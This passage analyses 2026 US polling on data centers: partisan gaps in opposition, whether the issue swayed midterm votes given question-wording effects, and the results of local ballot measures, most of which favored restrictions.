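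The gap in opposition grew by 13 ± 9 points, assuming each poll included about 700 voters for each candidate and weighting reduced precision as much as in Gallup's survey. The gap probably did widen, but the size of the change is very uncertain. The gap in support hardly changed, since support fell by similar amounts on both sides. But the share of Harris voters with no view either way fell from 31% to 25%, while among Trump voters it rose from 29% to 33%. With neutral answers left out, as before, the gap in opposition roughly doubled, from 11 to 21 points.

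Support among Trump voters fell by 11 points, more than the change's margin of error of about 7 points. By July they were evenly split on a facility they had favored by 19 points in January. Long and Blaeser (2026), in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*, describe attitudes as more sour and more polarized, and the figures support both descriptions.

Republican opposition must have risen in Annenberg's survey too, although its release gives party figures only for the summer. About half of its respondents were Democrats, 40% were Republicans and 10% were independents. If 54% of Republicans had already been opposed in the spring, the national figure of 49% would mean that only about 45% of Democrats were opposed, fewer than among Republicans. Gallup found the reverse in the same weeks. If the spring gap in Annenberg's survey was instead 12 points, as in Gallup's,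 and independents were near the Republicans, then roughly 55% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans were opposed. Opposition in both parties would then have risen by more than 10 points by the summer, and the gap would have widened only slightly.

Change Research found that the partisan gap widened little between December and April. Support for building data centers across the country fell from 56% to about 50% among Republicans and from 33% to about 24% among Democrats. The gap was 23 points in December and between 23 and 29 in April, depending on the version of the question. This result and POLITICO's could both be right, because the gap could have widened after April, when more Democratic politicians were calling for limits.

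People also linked the issue to the parties more than before. In October nearly half of Americans said Republicans were the party keenest on building data centers, up from 38% in January, according to *Poll: Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026), a POLITICO article reposted by the Governors' Wind Energy Coalition. Voters may have taken this link as a cue, or they may have noticed what candidates were saying. The article reports that total opposition had reached 50% but doesn't split that figure by party, so we can't tell from POLITICO's series whether the partisan gap kept growing after July.

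### Did data centers decide votes in the midterms?

Democrats who campaigned against data centers won some of the most prominent races on November 3. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown beat the Republican Jon Husted by about five points after running ads that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio."

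These victories don't show that the issue decided the races. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that anger about data centers hurt Republicans, but concedes that Trump and his party were unpopular on almost everything. Democrats could have won the same races on the cost of living alone.

NBC News and CBS News both reported exit poll results in which 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community, as did about three-quarters in the AP Voter Poll. The NBC and CBS figures may not be independent, because the two networks have traditionally shared a single exit poll.

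It is less clear whether the opposition changed anyone's vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) says the opposition benefited Democratic candidates, since most opponents of data centers backed them. But Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centers, so opponents would lean Democratic even if the issue had no influence on their votes.

A made-up electorate can show this. In it, 38% of voters are Democrats, 34% are Republicans and 28% are independents, and they oppose data centers at the rates CBS found (87%, 62% and 78%). Whatever they think of data centers, 95% of Democrats, 6% of Republicans and 55% of independents vote for the Democratic candidate. The Democrat then gets 54% of all votes but 59% of the votes of data center opponents. The extra 5 points come entirely from party loyalty. CBS also found that the many Republicans who opposed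 data centers still voted mostly for Republicans.

Asking voters directly produces answers that depend heavily on the question:

- In NBC's exit poll, 23% called AI and data centers a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major one. Government corruption (90%) and the cost of living (89%) were far ahead on the same measure.
- In the AP Voter Poll, about one in four called AI data centers crucial.
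- In NBC's October poll, 3% named AI data centers as the country's most important issue.

Lundry describes an experiment that shows why the answers vary so much. TrueDot.ai surveyed 1,952 registered voters in late October and split them at random into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' stances on data centers influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some." It first asked the other half whether those stances had influenced them at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Only 33% of that half reported an influence.

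OpenAI, which needs data centers, paid for the survey and had an interest in a low number. But respondents were split at random, so the 24-point difference must come from the wording or from chance, and chance is unlikely because the difference is about four times the margin of error. People who are asked "how much" may give some credit to any issue they care about. The 56% in NBC's exit poll could be inflated in the same way. The 3% figures could understate concern, because a voter who cares about five issues may name only one.

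Questions about hypothetical candidates aren't a good guide either. POLITICO's October poll found that 47% would be more likely to support a Democrat who opposed a local data center, and 36% said the same of a Republican. A committed Democrat can truthfully say she'd be more likely to support a candidate she already planned to vote for. The poll also found that 46% didn't know where their own House candidate stood on the issue, which limits how many could have based their vote on it.

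Groups with a stake in the result made stronger claims. The advocacy group Climate Power cited a Hart Research exit poll in which battleground voters preferred Democrats by 21 points on AI data centers, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). That lead shows which party voters preferred to handle the issue, but they may have preferred Democrats for other reasons. Rasmussen wrote that opposition had "a huge impact" on the midterms, but the results it published with that claim show only how many people were opposed.

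Some evidence points the other way. Before the election, campaign operatives in both parties told the *New York Post* that messages against data centers were performing poorly. *Reason* reports an analysis in which Democrats who ran ads on the issue tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Its writer suggests that Republicans had turned against data centers too, leaving less contrast between the parties. Democrats in difficult districts may also have been more willing to try the issue, in which case they would have done worse even without the ads.

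The available results can't separate the effect of data centers on the vote from the effects of the many other things that voters disliked in 2026. They are compatible with no effect, or with a small one that decided a few close races. A researcher could have measured the effect by randomly choosing some areas to see advertisements about data centers and others to see advertisements on another subject, then comparing the votes.

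### What did voters do when data centers were on the ballot?

Local ballot measures avoid this problem because people were voting on the data centers themselves. Lundry counted 47 measures in 10 states, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, counted fewer measures but found the same exception, in Harwood, North Dakota. Voters there rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. Miklian lists 42 results, all restrictive, perhaps because the list leaves out measures as general as Harwood's.

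About 260,000 people voted on the 47 measures, and 73% of them took the restrictive side. That is close to the 76% opposition in the exit polls and the 72% opposition in Gallup's poll, counting only people with an opinion because a ballot has no "neither" option.

The agreement is partly a coincidence, because most of these places were already in a dispute. The results also varied with what people were voting on.

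| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on whether to have data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratoriums and pauses | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Rules on process that don't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

(The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, set conditions on data centers that seek a tax break and passed with 87%.)

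Lundry concludes that voters reject a data center they can picture but are less sure about a procedure. The table fits that reading, but the procedures also applied to other kinds of development. In Sprigg Township, Ohio, where zoning passed with 53% of 627 votes, someone who disliked data centers could still have voted against zoning because it would restrict what she could do with her own land.

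Voters also overruled officials who had approved projects. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn four rezonings that the city council had passed in February, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed by the time of the vote. Earlier, in April, voters in Festus, Missouri, removed four city council members who had backed a $6 billion data center, Pluribus News reported. Festus is the clearest case of politicians losing their jobs over the issue, because it is much easier to link a vote to a data center in a small city with one large disputed project than in a race for Congress.
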